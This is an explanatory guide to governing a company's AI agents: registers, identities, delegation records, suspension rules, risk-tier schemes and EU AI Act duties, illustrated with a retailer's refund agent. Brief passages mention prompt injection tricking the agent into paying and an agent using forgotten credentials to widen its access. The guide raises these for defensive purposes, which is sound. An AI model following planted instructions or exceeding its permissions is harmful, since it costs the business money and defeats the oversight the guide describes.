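A supplier can add an agent to purchased software through a routine update, so the retailer should ask each supplier which features can act by themselves, and ask again after major updates. IMDA includes a case study from the pharmaceutical company MSD, which by default confines agents in purchased software to the supplier's own product. This limits what an overlooked agent can do elsewhere, but it helps less when the product itself holds sensitive data, as the retailer's helpdesk software does.

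Some agents start sub-agents that last only a few seconds, so a weekly scan would miss them. The software that starts these sub-agents has to log each one as it is created, with its parent, task and permissions. The register can then hold one entry for each type of sub-agent.

The retailer can check its register by starting with the systems that most need protection. It lists every account and key that connected to the payment service, order database and email system in the past 90 days, then matches each to a person, an ordinary program or a register entry. Any account or key left unmatched needs investigating. This check catches any agent that has its own credentials, wherever someone built it, but misses one that uses a clerk's login.

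### What an entry contains

There is no agreed list of fields for an agent's record. Booth, Fisher and colleagues were still asking in a February 2026 NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, what information an agent's identity should include and whether it should stay fixed or change with each task. The entry below has what the retailer needs to test the refund agent, trace its payments and stop it.

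| Field | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Identity | refund-agent-01, with its own credentials |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, refunds manager |
| Purpose | Decide refund claims on delivered orders and pay the valid ones |
| Model and version | The developer's September 2026 version, fixed until the retailer changes it |
| Instructions | Version 31, with a digital fingerprint of the text |
| Tools | Search orders; read customer records; write ticket notes; send emails; pay up to £200 without approval |
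| Data | Names, addresses, order histories and customers' messages |
| Authority | The head of customer service, who may approve refunds up to £1,000; expires 31 March 2027 |
| Depends on | The delivery agent, for delivery dates |
| Agents that depend on it | The returns agent, which reads its ticket notes to forecast stock |
| Risk tier | Pending until the other fields are complete |
| Last review | 16 November 2026, after a change to the instructions |

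The agent's owner and the person whose authority it uses are different people. Helen Marsh, the owner, is accountable for how the agent behaves, while the head of customer service has the authority to spend the money and has delegated part of that authority to the agent. If either leaves, the retailer has to update the entry, but only the head of customer service's departure calls into question whether the agent may still make payments.

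The permissions in the register should come from the systems that enforce them. If the owner types a payment limit of £200 from memory and the payment software allows £500, the register understates what the agent can spend. Copying the limit from the payment software every night avoids this.

### Giving an agent an identity

An agent needs its own account, as a new employee would. If the refund agent and two clerks share a login, no one can tell from the payment log which of them paid £180 on an invented claim. IMDA recommends a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. The agent's software signs each request with a secret key, and the payment system checks the signature before paying.

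Many teams give an agent a permanent API key, a long string that works like a password for software. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who obtains a copy can use it, and that it usually gives broad access to a service. A short-lived token is safer, because it allows only a few named actions on one service and soon expires. Under Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, the agent must also prove that it holds its secret key each time it presents the token, so a thief can't use a stolen token without that key.

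The retailer should then link each agent's identity to a named person. IMDA would also accept a link to a department or a supervising agent, but everyone in a department can assume that a colleague is responsible, and a supervising agent can't be held accountable. If one agent supervises another, the chain of links should end with a person.

IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. A clerk who may refund up to £100 can't set up an agent that refunds £200, but the head of customer service can. The rule only sets a maximum, and it excludes almost nothing if an IT administrator with access to every system sets up the agent. The retailer therefore also has to limit the agent's permissions to what the task needs.

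Finally, the retailer records who delegated which authority to which agent, for what purpose and until when. IMDA adds that the record should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person. For the cracked kettle, the record might begin with the head of customer service authorising the agent to pay up to £200 until 31 March. At 14:02 the customer passes the identity check, and the retailer's software issues a pass for her order alone, which allows a payment of up to £35 and expires in ten minutes. The agent uses it at 14:03. If the payment was wrong, an investigator can trace it through these steps to a person.

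A valid identity shows which agent made a request, but not whether the request was right. If text planted in a message tricks the refund agent into paying, the signature on the payment will still be genuine. An agent may also have more access than its entry lists. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain wider access.

### Where delegation becomes difficult

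These steps work best when one person delegates one task to one agent. IMDA acknowledges that current systems struggle when an agent acts for several people with different permissions. Suppose the retailer lets both clerks and the finance manager ask the refund agent about past refunds, but only the manager may see customers' bank details. If the agent holds all its users' permissions, a clerk can get the bank details by asking, but limiting it to the permissions they share stops it from giving those details to the manager. A separate pass for each question solves most of this problem, as long as the agent doesn't store the manager's answers in a memory it also uses for the clerks.

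Combining data is harder to control. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has assembled from several sources, and whether the user is entitled to see the result. A clerk at the retailer may be allowed to read both order histories and complaints in which customers mention an illness. An agent with access to both sources could produce a list of sick customers and what they buy in seconds, even though nobody at the retailer ever decided that the clerk could have one.

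Sub-agents also make the rules harder to apply. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists recursive delegation, where agents pass work to further agents, as a separate use case. IMDA says that authorisations should generally be non-transferable, so the refund agent shouldn't give its own authorisation to a sub-agent. The sub-agent needs a new one, no broader than the refund agent's, and a record of the whole delegation chain.

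Even that may not be enough, because spending limits add up. If the refund agent starts three sub-agents to handle three items in one order, and each has the parent's £200 limit, together they can pay £600 even though none has wider permission than the parent. The payment software has to count all their payments against a single limit.

### Identity standards in late 2026

Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity* found that no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026, so the retailer can't yet buy a product that meets one. Several older standards cover parts of the job. OAuth 2.0, which the Model Context Protocol already uses, governs how passes are issued to software. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and SCIM automatically creates and removes identities across systems. Newer specifications are meant to fill the gaps. Transaction Tokens, for example,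 would carry the original authorisation along a chain of agents so that it can be narrowed at each step.

NIST's own work is still at an early stage. Its concept paper, open for comment until 2 April, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards can apply to agents, using commercially available technology. The August blog post drew on the comments. On 15 September NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which apply to agents' tokens as well as people's. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, followed on 27 October. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November, reported more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper and still described the demonstration project as "planned". The practice guide that the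 project is meant to produce will therefore come later.

Governments face the same gap. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the intelligence official Doug Cossa as saying that the US government has no unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies.

The first NIST project will cover agents inside organisations but not external agents from untrusted sources. This leaves out the agents that some of the retailer's customers will send to claim refunds. NIST accepts that a business may be unable to tell such an agent from the customer, especially if the customer has shared a password with it. The retailer therefore cannot list these agents in a register. It has little reason to wait for the NIST project before recording its own agents, since existing standards already support separate accounts, short-lived passes and delegation records.

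### A register that can stop agents

A register that staff update once a quarter will often be out of date. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) makes this argument about banks, which have long kept inventories of their statistical models. In an inventory, a model's recorded inputs, outputs and test results are assumed to be fixed until someone reports a change. But an agent's developer can replace the underlying model, or a colleague can edit the agent's instructions, without the register entry changing.

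They propose connecting the register to the software that runs the agents, so that only agents marked as validated in the register can run. Software scans the agents' configuration files on a schedule and whenever someone changes one. It creates or updates each agent's entry and links the agent to any others it relies on. The agent must then pass its tests. Afterwards, the software compares the fingerprint of the instructions in use with the registered one, as often as every run for the riskiest agents, and suspends the agent if they differ. The scan finds only agents whose configuration files are in the places it searches, so the retailer would still have to look for agents on staff laptops.

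A new model version also suspends the agent until the agent passes its tests again. An update on a Friday evening could stop the refund agent from making any payments over the weekend, leaving clerks to handle every claim. The retailer's other agents will stop at the same time if they run on the same model. The retailer can avoid this by staying on a fixed version while it tests the new one, if the developer allows it.

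Narayanan and Nagaraj represent the register as a dependency graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output or calls it as a tool. At the retailer, arrows run from the delivery agent to the refund agent and from the refund agent to the returns agent. If an agent fails its tests, the rule suspends it and every agent reachable from it by following the arrows. A failure in the delivery agent would therefore suspend all three, while a failure in the returns agent would suspend only that agent.

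The rule works only on a map without loops, but real agents often form loops. For instance, the refund agent reads ticket notes that it wrote earlier. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle a loop by treating each pass through it as a separate agent on the map, up to a fixed number of passes.

The rule was tested in a simulation of a bank with 17 agents and 15 arrows between them. When the agent that executes trades was set to fail and the others to pass, the rule blocked 6 other agents and left 10 running. That number follows directly from the map, which would have given 4 if the agent that makes credit decisions had failed instead. The simulation used no language model and involved no real losses, so it shows that the rule does what its definition implies, but not whether suspending those agents would have protected a real bank.

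The result also depends on a complete map. If the bank had failed to record the arrow from the trading agent to the agent that monitors position limits, the rule would have blocked only 2 agents, and 4 others would have kept using suspect data.

Suspending many agents at once can itself cause harm. The 6 blocked agents included the position-limit monitor and the agent that sends alerts when a limit is breached. Blocking them would have switched off the bank's warnings just after its trading agent had failed, while the bank still held positions that needed watching. Narayanan and Nagaraj allow for false alarms elsewhere in their design. When an agent's written reasoning shifts only slightly from its usual pattern, a person reviews a sample while the agent keeps running, because reversing a mistaken suspension takes a full round of tests.

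The retailer could apply similar judgement to each arrow by recording in advance what should happen if the agent at its start fails. If the delivery agent fails, the refund agent could send claims that depend on a delivery date to a clerk and continue with the rest. The returns agent can stop, because its forecasts can wait a day. This takes more work than a single rule for every agent, and someone has to test each fallback before the retailer needs it.

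### Signs that a register is failing

The easiest sign to check for is an owner who has left, which the retailer can find by comparing the owners in the register with the list of current staff every month. Agents tend to outlast the projects they were built for and the people who ran them, and only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal process for retiring agents. An unused agent that keeps its credentials is also a likely source of the forgotten credentials that NIST warns about.

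The retailer can detect an unrecorded model update by comparing the version in the latest payment log with the version in the register. If they differ, the retailer has to repeat its safety and fairness tests.

Permissions that only grow are harder to notice. When an agent can't finish a task, someone asks for another permission, but nobody complains about one the agent doesn't need. The retailer can count the permissions it added and removed over the past year. If it added fourteen and removed none, the people reviewing the entries are probably confirming them without checking. They can start with a list of permissions that no agent has used for 90 days, though the owner may have good reason to keep a few, such as the power to email every buyer of a recalled kettle.

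## Sorting agents into risk tiers

The retailer can't put every agent through 3,000 test runs and a paired fairness test, and doing so for one that summarises internal meetings would waste time. It can use risk tiers to decide in advance how much scrutiny each agent gets. To assign tiers, the retailer has to know which facts about an agent matter and how to combine them. Published schemes use mostly the same facts but combine them so differently that the refund agent falls in the middle tier under one scheme and the high tier under another.

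### What makes an agent risky

IMDA treats risk as a function of the impact and likelihood of harm, and lists five factors for each.

| Factor | Affects | Risk is greater when the agent | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Impact | Works where errors are costly, or supports important processes | Pays out money |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Reads personal or confidential data, especially if it remembers them between sessions | Reads names, addresses and order histories |
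| Access to external systems | Impact | Can leak data to outsiders or overload their systems | Sends emails and payment requests |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Can change data, or has a wide range of actions | Has five tools, three of which change something |
| Reversibility | Impact | Does things that are hard to undo | Can correct a ticket note, but can't unsend an email |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Plans its own workflow | Follows a refund policy but judges each claim itself |
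| Task complexity | Likelihood | Has many steps or difficult judgements to make | Has few steps, though some claims are ambiguous |
| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | Reads material that outsiders control | Reads messages from anyone who writes in |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | Comes from a supplier that reveals little about it | Runs on a rented model |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Works with other agents or in feedback loops | Relies on the delivery agent and rereads its own notes |

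Access to external systems creates two risks because data flows both ways. The agent can send a customer's address to the wrong person, and a stranger can send the agent a message with a planted instruction. To find the second kind of weakness, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system to see what it can reach. In the refund agent, a stranger's message goes to the model, which can call the payment tool.

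IMDA's list is open-ended and has no weights. The retailer should add volume to it, because an agent that pays 20 refunds a day would otherwise look the same as one that pays 2,000. IMDA says elsewhere that speed and volume make errors worse, but neither is on the list.

The organisation chooses many of these factors. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes autonomy and authority as things an organisation designs into an agent. The Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) therefore advises deciding on an agent's tools, memory and checkpoints before fixing its final tier. It also classifies each deployment separately. If the retailer used the refund agent's software in another department to draft replies for clerks, with no payment tool, that would be a second deployment and might well get a lower tier.

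### Ways to combine the factors

Most organisations know the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Suppose the retailer calls an error minor if it costs less than £100, moderate up to £10,000, and severe above that. It calls an error rare if it happens less than once a month, occasional up to 30 times a month, and frequent above that. Each scale gives one to three points, and the two scores are added. A total of two or three means low risk, four means middle, and five or six means high.

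The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The retailer's grid does this. A fault that causes 1,000 errors of £90 each month costs £90,000, but it counts as frequent and minor, so it scores four, a middle rating. A fault that causes two errors of £11,000 each month costs £22,000, but it counts as occasional and severe, so it scores five, a high rating. Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Matrices do worst when frequent harms tend to be small and rare harms large, which is probably the pattern for most agents.

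Where the retailer can estimate both how often a harm will occur and how much it will cost, it should multiply the two numbers instead of using a matrix. It can do this for wrong refunds, but not easily for a leaked address or an unfair refusal, which have no agreed price. For those, a matrix at least makes people state how often they expect the harm and how bad they think it is. Ranking errors also matter less for tiers than for budgets, since two agents in the same tier get the same scrutiny whichever is riskier.

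A weighted score gives each factor a number and averages the numbers, counting some factors more than others if needed. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores each action an agent might take from 0 to 100. Its sample table has cut-offs at 30 and 60, and the agent may take any action that scores below 30 without human involvement. Suppose an action has five equally weighted factors, four scored at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the fifth, irreversibility, at 0.9. The average is 0.26, or 26 out of 100, so the agent may go ahead even though the action would be very hard to undo.

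Satta Chiris and Mishra partly address this by also calculating how unevenly the risk is spread. This action would score 64 out of 100 on their concentration measure. They advise a targeted review when the average is low but one factor dominates. But their sample cut-offs use only the average, so a company that copied the table and ignored the concentration measure would miss the problem.

An organisation can also multiply the factors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) rates a system's criticality, autonomy, access permissions and impact radius (the most harm one incident could plausibly do). The score is the product of the four ratings, according to the Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025). A simple content helper scores 1, and an agent that can change access policies in live systems scores 48. According to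 the Delegation Risk Framework's *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, each rating runs from 1 to 4, and scores up to 6 are low risk, 7 to 24 medium, and 25 or more high.

Of the 256 possible sets of ratings, 31 come out low, 105 medium and 120 high. Like averaging, multiplication understates the risk when only one factor is high. A system rated 4 for impact and 1 for everything else scores 4, which is low.

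The remaining approach sets an agent's tier by its worst factor, so one top score puts the agent in the high tier, however harmless it is in other respects. This avoids the failure in the AURA example, but it can put too many agents in the high tier.

### The worst-factor rule in practice

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026, applies this rule to twelve dimensions. An assessor scores each one 1, 2 or 3:

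- autonomy
- decision scope (how much of the organisation the agent's decisions affect)
- temporal coupling (whether one action sets off others)
- action authority (what the agent may do)
- system reach
- blast radius (how many people a failure could harm)
- persistence (what the agent remembers)
- reversibility
- control over other agents
- data sensitivity
- aggregation risk (harm from combining data)
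- data egress paths (ways for data to leave)

An agent is in the high tier if any of its scores is 3 or if it has the top autonomy level, where people only observe. Otherwise, it is in the middle tier if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and in the low tier if every score is 1.

Averaging the scores never changes an agent's tier, although the paper presents it as the way to separate low from middle. The average can't reach 1.5 without at least one score of 2, and a single 2 already takes the agent out of the low tier.

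The low tier is therefore very hard to reach. An agent qualifies only if a person is involved in every action, it remembers nothing, it uses no internal data, and it scores 1 on the other nine dimensions too. None of the paper's seven sample profiles, one for each type of agent, is in the low tier. A programmer's autocomplete tool, which can only suggest code, is in the middle tier because it remembers the current session and may see confidential code. An assistant that answers common questions is also in the middle tier, for much the same reasons.

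The high tier fills up quickly because a single 3 on any of the 12 dimensions puts an agent in it. If each dimension independently had a 10% chance of scoring 3, about 72% of agents would be in the high tier (1 − 0.9^12). Real scores aren't independent, since an agent that can spend money often also does things that are hard to undo. In the seven sample profiles, 11 of the 84 scores are 3s, about 13%. If 3s occurred independently at that rate, about 81% of agents would be in the high tier, but they cluster, so only four of the seven profiles (57%) are. Seven invented profiles can't show what a real company would find. Still, more than half is a lot for a tier that may require outside validation and board approval, because directors who had to approve most of the company's agents would soon stop reading the papers closely.

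*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* addresses the possible objection that it is too restrictive, citing voice technology in Britain's National Health Service that improved clinical efficiency despite having high-risk features. It argues that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that finding high-risk properties early helps developers build in protection.

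That is a good argument for the worst-factor rule, but it doesn't justify applying the rule to all twelve dimensions. The retailer could apply it only to action authority, reversibility, blast radius and data sensitivity, and let a 3 on any other dimension put the agent in the middle tier. With the same 10% chance of a 3 on each dimension, about 34% of agents would then be in the high tier.

### A score built from impact, autonomy and tools

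Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a score for banks that spreads agents more evenly:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Each agent gets an impact score from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, and one whose recommendations inform an important human decision scores 5. An agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system, with no person confirming its actions, scores 10. Each agent also gets an autonomy score from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions.

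Each tool adds points to the tools figure according to the damage it could do. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5, and one that only reads external data adds 1. A tool that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes adds 5. The total can't exceed 20, so the highest possible R is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20, or 38. The middle tier starts at 40% of that, which is 15.2, and the high tier at 75%, which is 28.5.

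The refund agent has two internal read-only tools (order search and customer records), one that makes reversible changes (ticket notes), and two that make irreversible changes (emails and payments). A refund counts as irreversible because, once it is paid, the retailer can only ask for the money back. The tools figure is 2 × 0.5 + 2.5 + 2 × 5, or 13.5. The agent's autonomy is 4, the level at which people handle exceptions but don't review routine actions. Suppose the retailer sets the impact at 6 because the agent spends money directly, but no more than £200 at a time.

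R = 0.6 × (6 × 4) + 0.4 × 13.5 = 14.4 + 5.4 = 19.8

This puts the agent in the middle tier. An impact of 9 would raise the score to 27.0 and keep it there, while an impact of 10 would raise the score to 29.4 and move the agent to the high tier.

The cap on tool points stops a long list of harmless tools from inflating the score. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of a document indexer with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Without the cap and weights, adding its tool points to impact times autonomy would give 32, a higher score than three of their middle-tier agents would get by the same method. With the cap and weights, it scores 9.2, which is low. Their 17 sample agents divide into four high, six middle and seven low. This is a more useful spread than ARC's, although Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the inputs themselves for a simulation.

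But the cap also hides real differences between tools. Forty read-only tools and four that make irreversible payments both score 20. A computer-use agent could score even lower, although it can take a huge range of actions. If the assessor lists its control of the screen as one irreversible tool, that tool adds 5 to the tools figure and only 2 to R.

### When assessors disagree

Under ARC's rubric, the refund agent is in the high-risk tier because one top score is enough to place an agent there. It gets the top score for action authority because it can carry out transactions in full by paying refunds.

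In the paper's own sample, however, the transaction agent scores 1 for action authority, which the rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise, even though it represents systems that carry out purchases, payments and claims. It also scores 1 for reversibility, meaning that everything it does can be undone. With no 3s, it lands in the middle tier. Correcting the action authority score alone would have put it in the high tier. The paper presumably aims to apply its own rubric correctly, so a busy manager can easily make the same mistake.

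Narayanan and Nagaraj's scale leaves similar room for disagreement. One assessor could put the refund agent in the high tier because it can write directly to a payment system without confirmation, which resembles the description of a 10. Another could give it a 6 and put it in the middle tier because of its £200 limit.

| Scheme | Scores for the refund agent | Tier | What a different assessor might do |
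|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Impact 6, autonomy 4, tools 13.5; R = 19.8 | Middle | Score impact 10: R = 29.4, high |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Criticality 2, autonomy 3, permissions 3, impact 2; product 36 | High | Score autonomy 2: product 24, middle |
| *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* | Action authority 3 | High | Copy the sample transaction agent's scores: middle |

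The worst-factor rule is especially sensitive to scoring errors because a single 3 puts an agent in the high tier. Suppose an assessor wrongly gives a 3 on 2% of the dimensions that deserve less. Over twelve dimensions, about 22% of the agents that should not be in the high tier will be placed there (1 − 0.98^12). A few such mistakes would have little effect on an average score.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* acknowledges that users may interpret its dimensions differently, and relies on detailed descriptions to limit the problem. It reports no test of how often two assessors agree, but a company can easily run one. Two people at the retailer separately score the same ten agents, using the permissions in the register instead of the owner's description. If they put three of the ten in different tiers, the descriptions of the dimensions need rewriting. Concrete rules help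 most, such as "any agent that can send money scores 3 for action authority". The agent's owner can supply facts but shouldn't be one of the two assessors, because a higher tier means more work for the owner. Narayanan and Nagaraj partly guard against this conflict of interest by having a bank's chief risk officer, or a delegate, countersign the impact score.

### Whether safeguards should lower the tier

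Disagreement between assessors at least becomes visible when two of them compare notes. Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula has a less obvious problem. Take an agent with the maximum impact of 10 and the maximum tools figure of 20, and have a person approve everything it does, so that its autonomy is 1:

R = 0.6 × (10 × 1) + 0.4 × 20 = 14

That is below 15.2, so one of the most dangerous agents the bank could build is in the low tier. A strict assessor would score it even lower, because the description of a 10 for impact assumes that nobody confirms the agent's actions. With approvals in place, the impact could be only 9 and R would be 13.4, so human approval would have reduced the score twice.

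The result also depends on the weights. If the product of impact and autonomy had a weight of 0.5, and tools had the same weight, the first version of this agent would score 15, above the cut-off of 14, and move up to the middle tier. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme, an agent rated 1 for autonomy and 4 for everything else scores 64, well into the high tier.

In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, low-tier agents need only a check on the distribution of their outputs before launch, while high-tier agents must also be tested with planted instructions and extreme inputs. The bank would therefore test this agent lightly because a person approves its actions, even though it doesn't know whether that person catches the agent's mistakes. People who approve a system's work all day can easily start accepting whatever it proposes.

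The retailer should therefore base tiers on inherent risk, the risk before safeguards are counted. The tier determines how thoroughly the retailer tests those safeguards, so the retailer can't assume beforehand that they work. Inherent risk is also more stable, whereas a tier that depended on approvals would have to change each time they weakened because a clerk left or the queue got long.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a safeguard. The £200 limit reduces risk, but so does the agent's lack of a tool for closing customers' accounts, and nobody would score the agent as if it had that tool. A workable rule is to count limits that other software enforces and that testers have tried to break, because those limits define what the agent can do. Approvals, monitoring and written instructions to the model don't count. If the £200 limit exists only in the instructions, the assessor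 should score the agent as though it could pay any amount the payment software allows.

To use Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula this way, the retailer can set autonomy to 5 for every agent, which turns the score into 3 × impact + 0.4 × tools. The refund agent scores 23.4 and stays in the middle tier, but an impact of 8 would now put it in the high tier. The agent with an impact of 9, the maximum tools figure and full human approval rises from 13.4 to 35, which puts it in the high tier. The document indexer rises from 9.2 to 14 and stays in the low tier.

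This approach has drawbacks. It puts more agents in the higher tiers and ignores real differences in how much they decide for themselves. Owners may also see little point in adding approvals that don't lower the tier. The retailer should give owners credit for safeguards when it assesses residual risk, the risk that remains after it has put the safeguards in place and tested them. It should use residual risk to decide whether to launch the agent and how much the agent may do alone. IMDA advises organisations to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, since some will always remain. An owner who wants a lower tier can remove a tool or have the payment software enforce a smaller limit.

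The retailer can now replace the pending tier in the register with "middle". It also records the score of 23.4, its reason for rating the impact 6, and a note that an impact of 8 would change the tier.

The delivery agent's two tools, for reading the courier's messages and updating delivery dates, give it a tools figure of only 3.5. With an impact of 3, it would score 10.4 and fall in the low tier. But because the refund agent relies on those dates, the assessor could give the delivery agent the same impact of 6. It would then score 19.4 and fall in the middle tier with the refund agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* applies a simpler rule, giving a system of several agents the highest tier of any agent in it. Either method prevents a team from getting a lower tier by splitting one risky agent into several that look harmless.

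### Objections to fixed tiers

*Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues that fixed tiers suit AI systems badly because the systems can change without crossing any formal boundary, as when a developer updates the model or people begin to rely on it more. For example, lenders classed credit-scoring systems as decision support, but reviewers deferred to the scores more and more until the systems were in effect making the decisions. The same could happen with the refund agent's £350 claims. If the clerk approves nearly all of them within seconds, the agent is in practice deciding those too, though the register still lists a person as the decision-maker.

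Engin and Hand would measure how decision-making authority, autonomy and accountability are divided between people and the system, and keep measuring while it runs. They would keep categories, but define them by adjustable cut-offs on those measurements. Lenders similarly score borrowers on a continuous scale and move the pass mark as the economy changes. Engin and Hand accept that nobody has yet developed validated measures for the three dimensions, and they warn that rules which change too often leave organisations unable to plan. Their paper is a commentary and presents no data of its own.

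They are right about drift, and ARC's paper acknowledges that its own assessment is only a snapshot. But if the cut-offs are adjustable, a manager whose agent has just been placed in the high tier has an incentive to argue that they are wrong. The retailer can get most of the benefit of adjustable cut-offs by fixing them for a year and tracking a few numbers during that time, such as the clerk's approval rate and the highest daily total of refunds. If one of them passes a level set in advance, the retailer assesses the agent again. Tiering on inherent risk also removes part of the problem, because the tier then doesn't depend on the clerk's attention, which can fade.

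A more radical objection is that some agents shouldn't be in any tier. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. ARC puts every such agent in the high tier, while Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme does so only when the agent's impact is also high. Neither scheme rules them out. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a three-tier scheme needs a fourth class, "do not deploy".

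A ban on full autonomy could be too broad a rule for one company, since it would forbid even Feng and colleagues' unsupervised calculator agent. But the retailer can treat some uses as unacceptable without deciding whether all fully autonomous agents are. A sensible test is whether an error could do serious harm that nobody could reverse or stop in time. An agent that can raise its own payment limit or delete the payment logs fails this test. The law may forbid other uses, and the EU's legal risk classes are separate from the retailer's own tiers.

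Dayos, a business software company with a case study in IMDA's framework, already has such a class. It built an agent for its internal IT requests and scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and software releases to live systems, though Dayos plans to reconsider some of these as safeguards improve. The case study comes from the company and gives no error rates, so it shows that the arrangement is practical but not how safe it is.

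Dayos sorts tasks, which is more precise than giving the whole agent one tier. The retailer could do the same, with £35 refunds in one class, £350 refunds in another, and changes to a customer's bank details in "do not deploy". The retailer still needs a tier for the whole agent, because a fault that affected every refund could cost up to £400,000 in a day, even though a single £35 refund looks trivial.

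### When to assess an agent again

A tier is valid only for the agent that the assessors looked at. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* calls for a new assessment when an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. The World Economic Forum adds incidents, gradual changes in behaviour and new countries. For purchased systems, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends scoring again at each contract renewal and whenever the buyer connects the system to something new. The retailer could use this list:

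| Event | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| A new tool or connection | It can now issue store credit |
| A higher limit or wider permission | The payment limit rises from £200 to £500 |
| Access to more sensitive data | It can read customers' bank details |
| A new use, group of customers or country | It starts handling claims from business customers |
| A large rise in volume | Refunds go from 2,000 to 10,000 a day |
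| A new dependency | Another agent starts acting on its ticket notes |
| An incident or near miss | It pays a batch of invented claims |
| A tracked number passing its set level | The clerk approves 99% of claims above £200 |

An increase in volume is easy to overlook because the agent's permissions stay the same. If an agent issues five times as many refunds, the same fault could lose five times as much money, but no input to Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula would change unless the assessor raised the impact score.

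A new model version changes nothing in the formula, so the calculated tier stays the same. Repeating the tests is usually enough, and the retailer needs to set a new tier only if the tests show that the agent can now do something it couldn't do before. This is most likely with computer-use agents, because a more capable model can do more through the same screen. If a new version turns out to have a serious flaw, the retailer should check every agent that runs on it. The World Economic Forum recommends considering shared models and tools when setting tiers, because one fault in them can spread to many agents.

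Small changes can add up without any of them triggering an assessment. The retailer might raise the payment limit from £200 to £230, then £265, then £300, and each step would look minor. Assessors should therefore compare the agent with the version they last assessed in full, so that they see the whole 50% rise. They should also set a date for the next full assessment, perhaps a year away, in case nobody reports the changes.

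## Checking what the law and regulators require

The retailer is also considering a hiring agent, a finished product that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for a manager. It has two read-only tools, for searching the applications and looking up the job description. The formula that gave the refund agent 23.4 gives this one 15.4 (3 × 5 + 0.4 × 1), which barely puts it in the middle tier. But the EU AI Act ranks the hiring agent as the riskier of the two, because its high-risk list includes software that ranks job candidates and doesn't include refund decisions.

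The retailer's tier reflects the damage an agent could do, and determines how thoroughly the retailer tests it. The legal class depends on what people use the agent for, and determines which duties are compulsory. An agent that can't change any records can still produce an unfair ranking that loses someone a job. The register therefore needs a separate field for the legal class, with the reasons and the date of the check. Legal duties apply even to agents in a low tier, and the lack of a legal duty doesn't justify skipping the 3,000 test runs.

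### The EU AI Act step by step

The Act can apply to a company outside the EU if people in the EU use what its system produces. The retailer has to check whether the Act applies as soon as the refund agent answers customers in Ireland.

The retailer then has to work out its role under the Act for each agent. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The retailer rents the model but built the refund agent around it, so it is both the provider and the deployer of that agent. It would buy the hiring agent ready-made, so the seller would be the provider and the retailer would be the deployer.

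The retailer next checks both agents against the Act's banned uses. The refund agent would break a ban if it exploited a customer's age or disability to push them into a seriously harmful decision. The hiring agent needs a closer look, because the Act forbids most systems that infer people's emotions at work, and the European Commission's guidelines extend this to job candidates. If the product can score enthusiasm from a video interview, the retailer has to switch that feature off. Breaking a ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two more bans, which affect neither agent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. They followed concern about "nudifier" apps, which make intimate images of people without their consent.

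The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, education, border control, access to essential services and judging whether a person is creditworthy. If the retailer let the refund agent decide which customers could pay in instalments, the agent would probably become high-risk, even if its model and tools stayed the same.

The hiring agent is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act exempts systems that do only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by date, but not if they profile people, and ranking candidates by their work history is profiling. The seller must manage the system's risks, document how it works and check that it complies with the Act before selling it. The retailer must follow the seller's instructions, assign oversight to staff with the training and authority to overrule the agent, keep the agent's logs for at least six months, and tell candidates that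 it uses the agent.

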